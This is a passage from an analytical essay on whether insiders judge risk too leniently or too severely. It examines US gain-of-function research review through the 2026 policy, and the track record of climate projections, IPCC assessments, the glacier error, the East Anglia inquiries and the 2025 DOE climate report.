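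Even with a narrow definition, staff could have been too lenient, because they had to interpret the undefined phrase "reasonably anticipated". A sympathetic official could accept an applicant's assurance that nothing dangerous would happen.

Such judgements can affect the count, as they did in 2025. President Trump issued an executive order directing agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research, and NIH's leaders asked NIAID to list the projects that could qualify. According to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIAID staff compiled a list and then "inappropriately" removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list.

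The specialists may have shortened the list because they could tell which projects were harmless, whereas their superiors had asked which projects might conceivably qualify. The shorter list could also be read as insiders protecting their field, but many of the projects that NIH did suspend seem poor candidates for a ban on making pandemic viruses. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among the more than 40 suspensions. Tuberculosis is a bacterial disease that already infects millions of people a year. Some experiments on it could be dangerous, for instance by making it resistant to drugs, but these awards supported basic research on how the bacterium works.

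The evidence therefore suggests that NIH referred few proposals mainly because the definition was narrow. The EcoHealth case makes it plausible that leniency also contributed, but one case, which the committee arguably decided correctly, cannot show how often staff misapplied the rule. To find out, independent reviewers would have to reread a random sample of the proposals that NIH did not refer, using the definition in force at the time and ideally without knowing what NIH had decided.

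Experts also disagree about whether the work is worth its risk, and their answers probably affect how strictly they want to read a definition. Of eight experts GAO interviewed, seven said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge, and seven said that it could pose safety and security risks. But they split four to four on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. GAO chose the eight for their range of views, so the split can't be generalized to the whole field. It suggests, though, that experts can agree that an experiment is dangerous and informative and still disagree about permitting it, because they expect different practical benefits.

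Grant reviewers may also favour research close to their own, but that is a question for the studies of expert judgement.

### The rules from 2024 to late 2026

In May 2024, the White House released a policy that required special review of more experiments than before, but it was narrower than a 2023 proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Both sides were fairly satisfied. In *The New York Times*, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) quoted Lipsitch, who gave the policy an A minus but complained that "the transparency is far from transparent". Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, also welcomed the policy but said its success would depend on how health officials interpreted it.

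NIH planned to apply the policy from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order calling for a stricter replacement. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced in June that the agency would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspend support for it elsewhere. NIH refused to consider exceptions, though it had considered them in 2014. Researchers had until the end of June to search their own projects for any such research that NIH had missed.

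By September 2025 the order's deadlines had passed without a replacement policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist and critic of the research, had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor before the agency let him go in August. He told Reason (2025) that it was "very disappointing" to see no policy emerge.

The government finally issued one on 20 July 2026. It bans funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. If a project only might produce such an outcome, an agency can fund it after an independent body has reviewed it and advised that the ban does not cover it.

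Scientists still make the first judgement, since an investigator must state in writing whether a proposal is dangerous or potentially dangerous. For potentially dangerous work, a committee at the investigator's institution, with at least five members who know the relevant science, helps assess the risks and plan how to avoid them. The funding agency checks these statements. The new review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency again makes the final decision.

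The review body differs more from its predecessor. ASPR requires it to have expertise ranging from microbiology and clinical medicine to ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It may also audit up to 25 per cent of the statements in which investigators said their work was not covered. P3CO never produced evidence about unreferred proposals, but these audits could supply it if the body publishes its findings.

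The incentives now favour caution. Under P3CO, flagging a proposal brought delay and perhaps rejection, while failing to flag it rarely had any consequence. Now an investigator who fails to recognise and report dangerous research can lose funding for up to five years, and the policy provides no comparable audit of unnecessary flags. Even a virologist who thinks the rules absurd has good reason to flag a doubtful project, so more flags would not show that virologists had become more worried.

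The definition still depends on expert opinion. A project has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if people with relevant scientific expertise would generally expect it to occur with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy excludes outcomes they would consider possible but highly unlikely. Honest experts could easily disagree about where that line falls, and those best able to judge often do similar work themselves.

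Lipsitch, who had cautiously supported the 2025 order, said that the ways of applying the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' professional society, was more critical, saying that the broad categories could impede the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

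The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review body. Its members do not appear to have been announced. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance to institutions and another gives them 180, so the deadline either passed on 17 November or falls in January 2027. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still listed NIH's guidance as something to watch for. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects on NIH's list will remain paused until both the guidance and the review body are in place. The pause includes any projects that the new reviewers would consider harmless.

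## Climate projections compared with what happened

Climate scientists learn after a few decades whether their projections were correct, while reviewers of virus experiments almost never learn whether they judged a danger correctly. The IPCC has published projections of temperature and sea level since 1990, and thermometers, tide gauges and satellites have measured both since then.

*Climate change prediction* records that some sceptics call global warming a hoax, while others say scientists exaggerate it to win attention and research money. A better version of the charge is that climate scientists could exaggerate without being dishonest, because they build the models, help choose the emissions assumptions and assess one another's results, and alarming results attract more notice than dull ones. *RCP8.5*, an article from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes climate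 regulation, adds that an extreme emissions scenario misinformed many costly rules. If these criticisms are right, the projections should have shown much more warming than was measured.

### Wrong models and wrong emissions

A climate projection predicts how much the temperature will change if greenhouse gases and other influences change in a certain way. It can fail because the model responds too strongly or too weakly to the gases, or because the world emits more or less than the modellers assumed.

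Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, separated these errors by comparing warming with "forcing", the push that greenhouse gases and other influences give to the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre. For each projection, and for the real world, they calculated

$$\text{TCR}_{\text{implied}} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F_{\text{anthro}}},$$

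where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF_anthro is the change in forcing caused by people, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7. The result, the implied transient climate response, is roughly how much the world would have warmed by the time carbon dioxide had doubled.

Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming per decade on the assumption that forcing would grow by 0.6 watts. Its implied response is 3.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 1.85°C. If the world then warmed by 0.2°C per decade while forcing grew by 0.4 watts, the observed response would also be 1.85°C. The projected warming would be 50 per cent too high because the assumed growth in forcing was 50 per cent too high, even though the model had the climate's response to forcing right.

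Hausfather and colleagues argue that climate modellers shouldn't be expected to foresee economic growth or new technology, which is reasonable when testing the physics. But a government that planned around the projection would have been misled whether the error came from the physics or from the emissions assumptions. And if scientists habitually assumed high emissions, correcting for actual emissions would hide that. It is therefore useful to score projections both with and without the correction.

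The length of the comparison matters too, because temperatures vary from year to year. In *Model-data-comparison, Lesson 2* (2008), the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf argued that eight years were too few to test a trend and that 17 were enough. He also objected to tests that use a projection's central line and ignore the range around it.

### Temperature

Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues ran an early test in *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections* (2007). They checked the IPCC's 2001 projections, which started in 1990. The world had warmed by 0.33°C in 16 years, which was in the upper part of the projected range. They warned that natural variability might explain the high warming, and it probably did. By 2010, a few cooler years had lowered the trend from 0.22°C per decade to between 0.17 and 0.19°C, within the projected 0.15 to 0.20°C. These figures come from *Updated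 graphs of Rahmstorf et al. (Science 2007)*, by PIK, Rahmstorf's institute in Potsdam.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and frequent critic of climate research, compared the projections in all four of the IPCC's reports up to 2007 with the temperature record. In a 2008 letter to *Nature Geoscience*, he concluded that temperatures were at the low end of the 1990 report's range and the high end of the 2001 report's range. That January, he had credited the IPCC with "a pretty good track record", especially after it lowered its projections in 1995 (Pielke 2008, *Verification of IPCC Temperature Forecasts 1990, 1995, 2001, and 2007*).

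Pielke did not think the later reports deserved full credit, because their projections started years before publication and the authors could already see part of the outcome. He compared this to forecasting the day's weather at six in the evening. Rahmstorf and colleagues had already written that modellers did not tune the 2001 projections to recent temperatures. That does not fully answer Pielke, since the IPCC's authors could have favoured assumptions that fitted those temperatures without adjusting any model. It is safer to judge the projections only on the years after publication.

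Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 climate projections with measurements, 14 of them from papers published between 1970 and 1993 and three from the first three IPCC reports. They followed each projection from its publication to 2017, or to its end date if that came earlier. They counted a projection as consistent with the measurements if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between them included zero.

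| Result | Warming over time | After correcting for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 10 | 14 |
| Too much warming, or too sensitive | 4 | 2 |
| Too little warming, or not sensitive enough | 3 | 1 |

The best-known failure is the projection that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988. The scenario he called most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. Forcing in that scenario grew 27 per cent faster than in reality, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, which include refrigerants that countries later phased out. Once that difference is accounted for, the model was about a fifth too sensitive, which is within the margin of error.

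The increase from 10 to 14 makes the correction look more helpful than it was. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, in which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average score was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Scores rose for Hansen's main scenarios and the first IPCC report but fell for several models from the 1970s. Those models ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made them too sensitive, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two mistakes roughly cancelled out. The 17 results are also not independent, because five came from two of Hansen's papers.

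Another problem with the correction is that it can remove errors caused by gaps in the science as well as those caused by wrong guesses about what people would do. Forcing in the IPCC's 1990 report grew 55 per cent faster than actual forcing, and the report's projection does very well after adjustment. But part of the excess arose because the report left out aerosols, the fine particles from burning coal and other fuels that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. When the IPCC included aerosols in 1995, and also assumed lower emissions, its best estimate of warming by 2100 fell by about a third.

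Hausfather and colleagues found that past projections did not systematically overestimate or underestimate warming. They also found that most of the older projections assumed too much carbon dioxide, in some cases by as much as 40 parts per million, which by itself would have led to overestimates of warming.

The result of comparing climate projections with actual warming can depend on the year the comparison ends. In *Global Temperature Trends and IPCC*, Pielke (2013) calculated that the world had warmed about half as fast as the IPCC's 1990 report predicted, and more slowly than its three later reports projected. The 1990 report's central projection was a rise of about 1°C by 2025. The actual rise since 1990 has been roughly three-quarters of that, so the report overshot, but by much less than it seemed to in 2013. Human-caused warming since pre-industrial times had reached 1.37°C by 2025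 and should pass 1.5°C in about four years, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Earth System Science Data, 2026).

Insiders did much of this checking. Hansen helped to write the 2007 comparison, and Gavin Schmidt, who co-wrote the 2020 one, works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's model. Pielke told Schmidt in 2008 that people with "a vested interest in predictions" should not verify them. He was right in principle, and critics make the same objection to virologists who review virology. The objection matters less here because the measurements are public, Hausfather and colleagues released their code, and Pielke's own check of the later reports reached much the same result.

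### Sea level

The IPCC's projections were less accurate for sea level. Rahmstorf and colleagues found that satellites had measured a rise of 3.3 ± 0.4 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, while the 2001 report's best estimate was under 2 mm a year. They cautioned that the period was short, but the gap remained in data to late 2010, with 3.3 mm a year measured and 1.9 mm projected. A 2012 follow-up by Rahmstorf and two colleagues, which the Skeptical Science blogger dana1981 (2012) summarises, found that sea level was rising about 60 per cent faster than the central projections in the 2001 and 2007 reports.

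The earlier reports do not fit this pattern. Pielke found in his letter that the 1990 report's best estimate of sea level rise was too high. The next report projected a rise of almost 8 cm over 30 years. Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf checked that projection in 2025 and found it was close to the actual rise of 9 cm. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes the result.

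Calling the projection "spot on" is generous, because its errors partly cancelled. It underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, but the total was only about 1 cm too low, so the rest of the calculation must have been roughly 1 cm too high. In the mid-1990s, the IPCC's authors knew little about how warm seawater could undermine Antarctic ice from below, and Greenland's ice has also flowed into the sea faster than they expected. A forecast that relies on cancelling errors may not stay accurate, particularly if the ice sheets contribute more of the rise in future.

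More recent projections have done better so far. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* tested the projections in the IPCC's 2013 report region by region. With natural variability filtered out, the measurements fell within the projected 90 per cent range across 96 per cent of the ocean. The projected contribution from melting ice and other added water tended to be too high this time. But the projections and measurements still overlap for only a short period. *Reconciling global mean and regional sea level change in projections and observations*, by Wang, Church and colleagues (2021), points out that natural variability makes trends hard to detect in only 12 years of data.

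None of these comparisons tests the outcome that worries scientists most, the collapse of a large part of the Antarctic ice sheet. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026), from a group that campaigns on the issue, summarises a study published that April. The study suggests that planners may need to prepare for at least a metre of rise this century, given current emissions trends, geopolitical instability and the lack of policies that would achieve the lowest emissions scenarios. It also notes that projections may be too low because ice sheet models cannot adequately capture some processes. Climate scientists have to judge the risk of a collapse before they can check their projections against one, as Teller had to do with reactor accidents.

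### The highest emissions scenario

The charge that climate projections are too severe is strongest against a scenario called RCP8.5, which researchers published in 2011. It assumed that the world's carbon dioxide emissions would triple by 2100 and that coal use would grow about fivefold. Its designers meant it as a bad case, and it stood at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world without new climate policy.

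Many researchers and journalists presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future to expect if governments did nothing. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. They estimate warming by 2100 at around 3.5°C in the average scenario without new policy and near 4.5°C in RCP8.5, so anyone who treated RCP8.5 as the expected future overestimated warming by about 1°C.

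In the early years, this mistake was easier to make than it now seems. Global emissions had grown by 30 per cent in the decade before 2011. Pielke himself wrote in 2008 that emissions were most closely following the highest of the IPCC's earlier scenarios. *Climate change prediction* lists fast-growing emissions among the signs that scientists had been too mild. Emissions growth then slowed, and the evidence began to suggest the opposite.

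Researchers in the field made the corrections, but slowly. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario. In 2020 Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop treating it as the most likely outcome. In its 2021 report the IPCC noted that experts considered emissions this high unlikely, but it still used the scenario's successor, SSP5-8.5, in many of its projections.

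In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out the scenarios for the IPCC's next report in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They called emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. Other critics think RCP8.5 was never plausible. If they are right, progress on clean energy cannot explain its removal. Van Vuuren and colleagues concede that plausibility is subjective, and they decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios.

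According to CEI, the new highest scenario has about 40 per cent less cumulative carbon dioxide than SSP5-8.5. Hausfather, Peters and Forster expect it to produce about 3.3°C of warming by 2100, with a range of 2.5 to 4.4°C, compared with 2.8°C for the medium scenario, which follows current policies. Even the lowest new scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century, according to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*.

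On 16 May 2026 President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (Yandell, 2026) explains that the revision was scheduled and partly reflected the world's progress in moving away from fossil fuels. The scenario team belongs to the World Climate Research Programme, not to the IPCC, the committee Trump meant. A scenario is an assumption about emissions, so discarding one does not show that climate models miscalculated its effects. The revision does mean that studies of floods, crops or deaths that used RCP8.5 as the expected future overstated the likely damage.

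Pielke (2026) made a more careful complaint in *Fool Us Once*, published in September. He wrote that the misuse of RCP8.5 had grown because nobody corrected the early mistakes. He accused Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells of bringing RCP8.5 back in a *New York Times* article, which used the new scenarios to describe alarming "forecasts". He objected that the IPCC does not make forecasts, much the same objection Rahmstorf had made to him in 2008. Pielke has a good case about the delay, at least, since nine years passed between the 2017 paper and the scenario's retirement.

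### Models that were too sensitive

A second error that made projections too severe does concern the physics. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if carbon dioxide doubled and stayed there. In 2021 the IPCC estimated it at about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. Several of the newest models built for that report gave more than 5°C. Some of these also simulated faster warming over recent decades than scientists measured.

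In 2007 the IPCC based its headline projections on the average of the available models. In 2021 it instead gave weight to observed warming and other evidence on climate sensitivity, which kept the most sensitive models from pulling up the result. Other researchers often kept using the plain average, so their projections were higher than the IPCC's.

Projections still depend on the method used. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) combines the models statistically and compares the result with a projection based on the IPCC's estimate of how temperature responds to cumulative emissions. The combined models give higher temperatures up to 2100 and a narrower range of uncertainty. Most of those years are still to come, so we cannot yet tell which projection is right. Hausfather and colleagues' favourable evaluation of older models does not answer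 this either, because they tested no models newer than 2007.

### An ice-free Arctic

In September 2007, Arctic sea ice shrank to a record low. *Climate change prediction* recounts that the ice retreated much faster than in any model in the IPCC's report of that year, and that less ice remained than in the report's worst case.

Some individuals then made the opposite error and predicted much faster ice loss than occurred. In December 2007 Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, said that the Arctic Ocean might have no summer ice by 2013. Two years later Al Gore, the former US vice-president, cited Maslowski's work when he said there was a 75 per cent chance that the ocean would be ice-free in some summer months within five to seven years. Maslowski said he had not given Gore that figure. In 2012 Peter Wadhams, an ocean physicist at Cambridge, predicted that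 the summer ice would disappear by 2015 or 2016.

Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than a million square kilometres of ice remain. The lowest September extent up to 2025 was about 3.4 million, in 2012. Maslowski and Wadhams relied heavily on a few years of unusually fast loss. Both were specialists who had studied the ice for years, so ignorance of the subject doesn't explain their forecasts. No new record low has been set since 2012, which also makes the IPCC's models look less mild than they did when *Climate change prediction* appeared that year.

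### Official assessments and public statements

| What someone projected | What happened | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, IPCC 1990 | Less warming, largely because forcing grew more slowly | Severe |
| Temperature, IPCC 1995 and 2001 | Close to the projections | Little or none |
| Sea level, IPCC 1990 | Rose less than the best estimate | Severe |
| Sea level, IPCC 1995 | Rose 9 cm instead of almost 8 | Slightly lenient |
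| Sea level, IPCC 2001 | Rose 3.3 mm a year instead of 1.9 | Lenient |
| Arctic summer ice, models in the IPCC's 2007 report | Shrank faster, at least until 2012 | Lenient |
| Arctic summer ice, individual forecasts for 2013 to 2016 | Did not disappear | Severe |
| Emissions, when people read RCP8.5 as business as usual | Grew much more slowly | Severe |

*Climate change prediction* is right that the IPCC's physical science reports were not generally alarmist, but its claim that they leaned towards mild estimates holds mainly for ice and sea level in the 2001 and 2007 reports. Scientific restraint may explain those errors, but ignorance about how ice sheets behave could also explain many of them. The paper drew on several reviews that used much of the same data. It also concentrated on physical science, while a notorious error on the severe side, the claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish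 by 2035, was in the IPCC's 2007 volume on impacts.

The worst overestimates of severity came from individuals, or from researchers who used a scenario in a way its designers had not intended. An IPCC report has to satisfy many authors and reviewers, but a scientist can give an interview without anyone else's approval. The climatologist Stephen Schneider openly described the temptation to exaggerate, saying that to win public support, scientists have to "offer up scary scenarios" and play down their doubts. Sceptics often leave out the end of that remark, where he said that each scientist must balance being effective against being honest, and that he hoped this would mean being both.

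A few famous forecasts don't show that climate scientists usually exaggerate in public. People remember the prediction that the Arctic would be ice-free by 2013 because it was so extreme, and nobody has scored a representative sample of scientists' public statements the way Hausfather and colleagues scored models. The closest is a 2008 study in which the climatologist James Risbey found that the science of the time mostly justified words such as "catastrophic" and "irreversible" in writing about climate change. He did not compare those words with what later happened.

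## Inquiries and interviews on how climate assessments are written

Comparing old projections with later measurements shows where the IPCC was too mild or too severe, but not why. Researchers have interviewed scientists who wrote climate assessments to find out the reasons. A false claim about glaciers and a theft of emails led many people to suspect climate scientists of exaggerating, and the official inquiries that followed looked mainly for that fault.

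### Least drama

*Climate change prediction*, by Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer, argues that scientists err "on the side of least drama", meaning that they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. Scientists learn to value restraint and distrust emotion, which makes it hard for them to announce something as dramatic as the collapse of an ice sheet. Researchers also usually want 95 per cent confidence before they call an effect real, which protects them better against false alarms than against missed dangers.

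Critics who call scientists alarmists also push them toward caution. But the four doubt that politics explains all of it, because geologists were just as cautious about a question in which no industry had a stake. In the 1980s, many resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too spectacular.

Their first climate-related case is about ozone. In January 1992 NASA found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical above the Arctic, and in February it warned that an ozone hole could open there that spring. The rest of the winter was unexpectedly warm, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of creating a panic for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another federal agency suggested the work was "Chicken Little research". NASA decided to issue no more press releases on the subject until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic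 ozone hole formed in 2011.

NASA's warning overstated the danger, so the episode shows only that scientists can suffer for raising false alarms. The evidence that such experiences softened later assessments comes from interviews. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped to discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said in 2009 that climate scientists' best guesses were often more pessimistic than the figures in IPCC reports. Neil Harris, who contributed to two of those reports, thought that each had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He put this down partly to the industry's attacks on Ben Santer, who had led the chapter of the 1995 report that attributed warming to people.

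The second case is the West Antarctic ice sheet, whose disintegration could raise the sea by three to six metres over centuries or millennia. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, scientists saw parts of the sheet changing much faster than their models had predicted. The IPCC assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at about its recent rate, and projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by 2100. It could instead have used the models with a warning, listed several rough estimates, or described its projection as a probable minimum. Soon after the report, individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

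Several of the IPCC authors told interviewers this was the best judgement they could make with the information they had. That may be true, and nobody will know for decades how far off the range was. But the authors knew the ice was speeding up, and by not estimating how much more it would speed up, they in effect assumed it wouldn't speed up any further. The report did include a caveat, but readers who looked only at the range would have missed it.

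### How agreement removes the high estimate

Oppenheimer, Oreskes and five colleagues extended this work in the book *Discerning Experts* (2019), which covers assessments of acid rain, ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet. Stewart (2021), in *Book Review*, explains that they used archives and 47 interviews with 42 scientists. They found no fraud or deliberate manipulation, but scientists tended to underestimate how severe threats were and how fast they would develop.

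One of their explanations is that scientists want to speak with a single voice, because they fear that officials will treat any public disagreement as an excuse to do nothing. *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, a Scientific American article by three of the book's authors, illustrates the effect. Suppose most experts think the answer to a question is between 1 and 10, while a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts that 1 to 10 is possible, so the group reports that range and leaves out the 100. Similarly, the experts on West Antarctica disagreed about whether the ice could disintegrate soon, so they reported only what they all agreed on, that it probably would in the long run.

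This makes an assessment lenient only if the disagreement is about the upper end. If a few experts had thought the answer could be as low as 0.1, the same procedure would have dropped the reassuring estimate instead. Climate risks often have a long upper tail. One large set of model runs gave a nearly 5 per cent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by more than 8°C. The search for agreement should therefore usually make climate assessments milder, but not necessarily those in other fields.

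The IPCC has since found a way to report extreme outcomes beyond the likely range. Its authors can agree that the evidence for a claim is weak without agreeing on the claim itself. The 2021 report gave a likely range for sea-level rise and added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions.

The people who ran some of the ozone assessments also worried that their results might seem biased. They did not invite F. Sherwood Rowland, who had helped to discover that industrial chemicals could destroy ozone, because he had made political statements in favour of preventing that damage. He later shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

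The research on least drama could itself be biased by an insider's views. Oppenheimer has long been an IPCC author, and in 2007 he publicly criticised the decision about Antarctic ice that the two studies later examined. O'Reilly conducted the interviews on that case, which reduces this risk somewhat. The researchers also chose their cases after the outcomes were known, from subjects they already knew, and Stewart complains that the book makes sweeping generalisations from only three cases. A fairer test would choose the assessments before anyone looked at the outcomes, and compare each published figure with what its authors had privately estimated at the time. Shanklin's remark is roughly this kind of evidence, but it is one man's recollection.

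### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The least-drama hypothesis cannot explain the IPCC's most embarrassing error. The 2007 volume on impacts gave a very high likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the world kept warming at its current rate. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt that fast. The claim came from a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 *New Scientist* article based on remarks by an Indian glaciologist. None of these sources was peer-reviewed.

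The error could have been caught in review, when Japan's government asked how certain the draft statement was, but the authors did not give a proper answer. In November 2009, when an Indian government paper questioned whether the glaciers were retreating unusually fast, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". The IPCC admitted the error two months later, after glaciologists, including Graham Cogley of Trent University in Canada, had traced the source of the date. The IPCC's volume on physical science, which glacier specialists had helped to write, never contained the claim.

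A British newspaper quoted Murari Lal, who helped lead the chapter on Asia, as saying that the authors included the date to encourage politicians to act. If true, this would be a clear case of people making a severe error because they were committed to preventing the harm, but Lal denied saying it. Carelessness is enough to explain how the date got in, but a careless claim that the glaciers were safe might not have lasted as long.

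Evidence for a wider tilt came from the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, which checked the regional chapters of the same volume in 2010. It found no errors that undermined the main conclusions, but it found that the summaries had mostly picked out the harmful effects of warming. The agency thought this was defensible as a way of warning about risks, provided the IPCC told readers it was doing so.

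In March 2010 the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The economist Harold Shapiro led the review, which did not reassess the science. The council judged the process successful overall, but found that the impacts volume expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence. Every chapter already had review editors responsible for making sure authors addressed reviewers' comments, and the council wanted them to use their authority more firmly. It also found that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its authors or leaders, and the IPCC adopted one in 2011.

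The two volumes of the same report erred in different directions. The physical scientists left out a danger they could not calculate, while the impacts authors included one that nobody had calculated. Both groups presumably cared about climate change, but their sources and customs constrained them to different degrees.

### The East Anglia emails

In November 2009 someone stole more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia and posted them online. The unit, then directed by Phil Jones, maintained one of the main records of global temperature. In one message Jones described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". In another he wrote that he would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report. Several inquiries followed, of which these were the most important:

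| Inquiry (2010) | What it examined | What it cleared | What it criticised |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons science committee | Jones's conduct and the release of data, with one day of hearings | Jones's scientific reputation | The university's handling of freedom-of-information requests |
| Panel under Lord Oxburgh | Eleven of the unit's papers | No deliberate malpractice | Too little help from professional statisticians |
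| Review under Sir Muir Russell | The emails, the data, peer review and the unit's part in the IPCC | The scientists' rigour and honesty | A lack of openness and a misleading graph |
| Pennsylvania State University | The conduct of Michael Mann, who had exchanged many of the emails | No research misconduct | Sharing other people's unpublished papers without clear permission |

The "decline" was in tree-ring records, not in the temperature. After about 1960, some of these records stopped following thermometer readings. For the cover of a 1999 report by the World Meteorological Organization, Jones replaced the end of the tree-ring series with thermometer readings, with no explanation on the graph. Russell's team called the graph misleading. Readers could not see that some tree rings had failed to register recent warming, and that failure is a reason to wonder how well tree rings record warm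 periods in the distant past.

This error made the case for unusual warming look tidier than it was, but it may have had the same cause as the missing Antarctic estimate. The wish to speak with one voice can lead scientists to leave out an inconvenient doubt as easily as a frightening possibility. In another email from 1999, a British colleague worried that including the awkward tree-ring series in an IPCC summary "dilutes the message rather significantly".

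The IPCC's 2007 report discusses both papers, so Jones did not succeed in keeping them out. One was by Ross McKitrick, an economist and critic of mainstream climate science. As a reviewer, he had complained when the drafts ignored his paper, and he still objected to how the final version dismissed his results.

The inquiries could themselves be accused of insider leniency. The university commissioned both the Oxburgh and Russell inquiries, Oxburgh chaired a wind-energy company, and a member of Russell's panel had worked at the university for years. Jones had asked a colleague to delete emails about the IPCC report, and in 2011 the House of Commons committee complained that Russell's review had not fully investigated this. Russell's team also downloaded public weather-station data, wrote its own program in under two days and got much the same temperature trend as the unit had. This was the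 most convincing finding because others could repeat the work without having to trust the inquiry or the unit.

### Five critics write an assessment

In 2025 the US government appointed assessors with the opposite commitment. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, who used to run a fracking company, chose five researchers known for thinking that others exaggerate the danger of climate change. They were the atmospheric scientists John Christy and Roy Spencer, the climatologist Judith Curry, the physicist Steven Koonin, and McKitrick. Shortly before, the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

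The government published the group's report on 29 July 2025, along with a proposal to repeal the "endangerment finding", the 2009 decision by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That decision was the legal basis for limiting emissions. The Department of Energy's *Climate* summarises the group's claims. The group says that warming caused by carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that aggressive efforts to prevent it could do more harm than good. It also says that US records do not support claims that hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts have become more frequent or intense, that extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow, and that American policy will have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate.

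More than 85 scientists organised themselves to review the report in the 30 days allowed for comments. Dessler and Kopp give many examples of selective evidence in *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*. The Working Group stressed that the number of hurricanes reaching the US coast had not risen. This is true, and climate scientists had expected it, but the Working Group ignored evidence that hurricanes were growing stronger and wetter. It saw "no obvious acceleration" in sea level rise and offered no statistics, although the global rate had more than doubled, from about 2 mm a year in 1992 to 4.6 mm in 2024. To argue that models overestimate warming, it cited the US Corn Belt, which covers less than 1 per cent of the planet and where changes in land use and natural variability have largely offset the warming.

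In *Factcheck*, Tandon, Hickman and colleagues asked climate scientists, including some whose work the group had cited, to check individual statements. They collected more than 100 that the scientists called false or misleading. These included both plain errors and omissions. One scientist's only objection to the statement that carbon dioxide promotes plant growth was that it left out the other effects on crops. But some of the errors are easy to confirm. The group cited a 2024 paper as evidence that the greening of the planet showed no sign of slowing, although according to the paper's own abstract, drought had slowed it.

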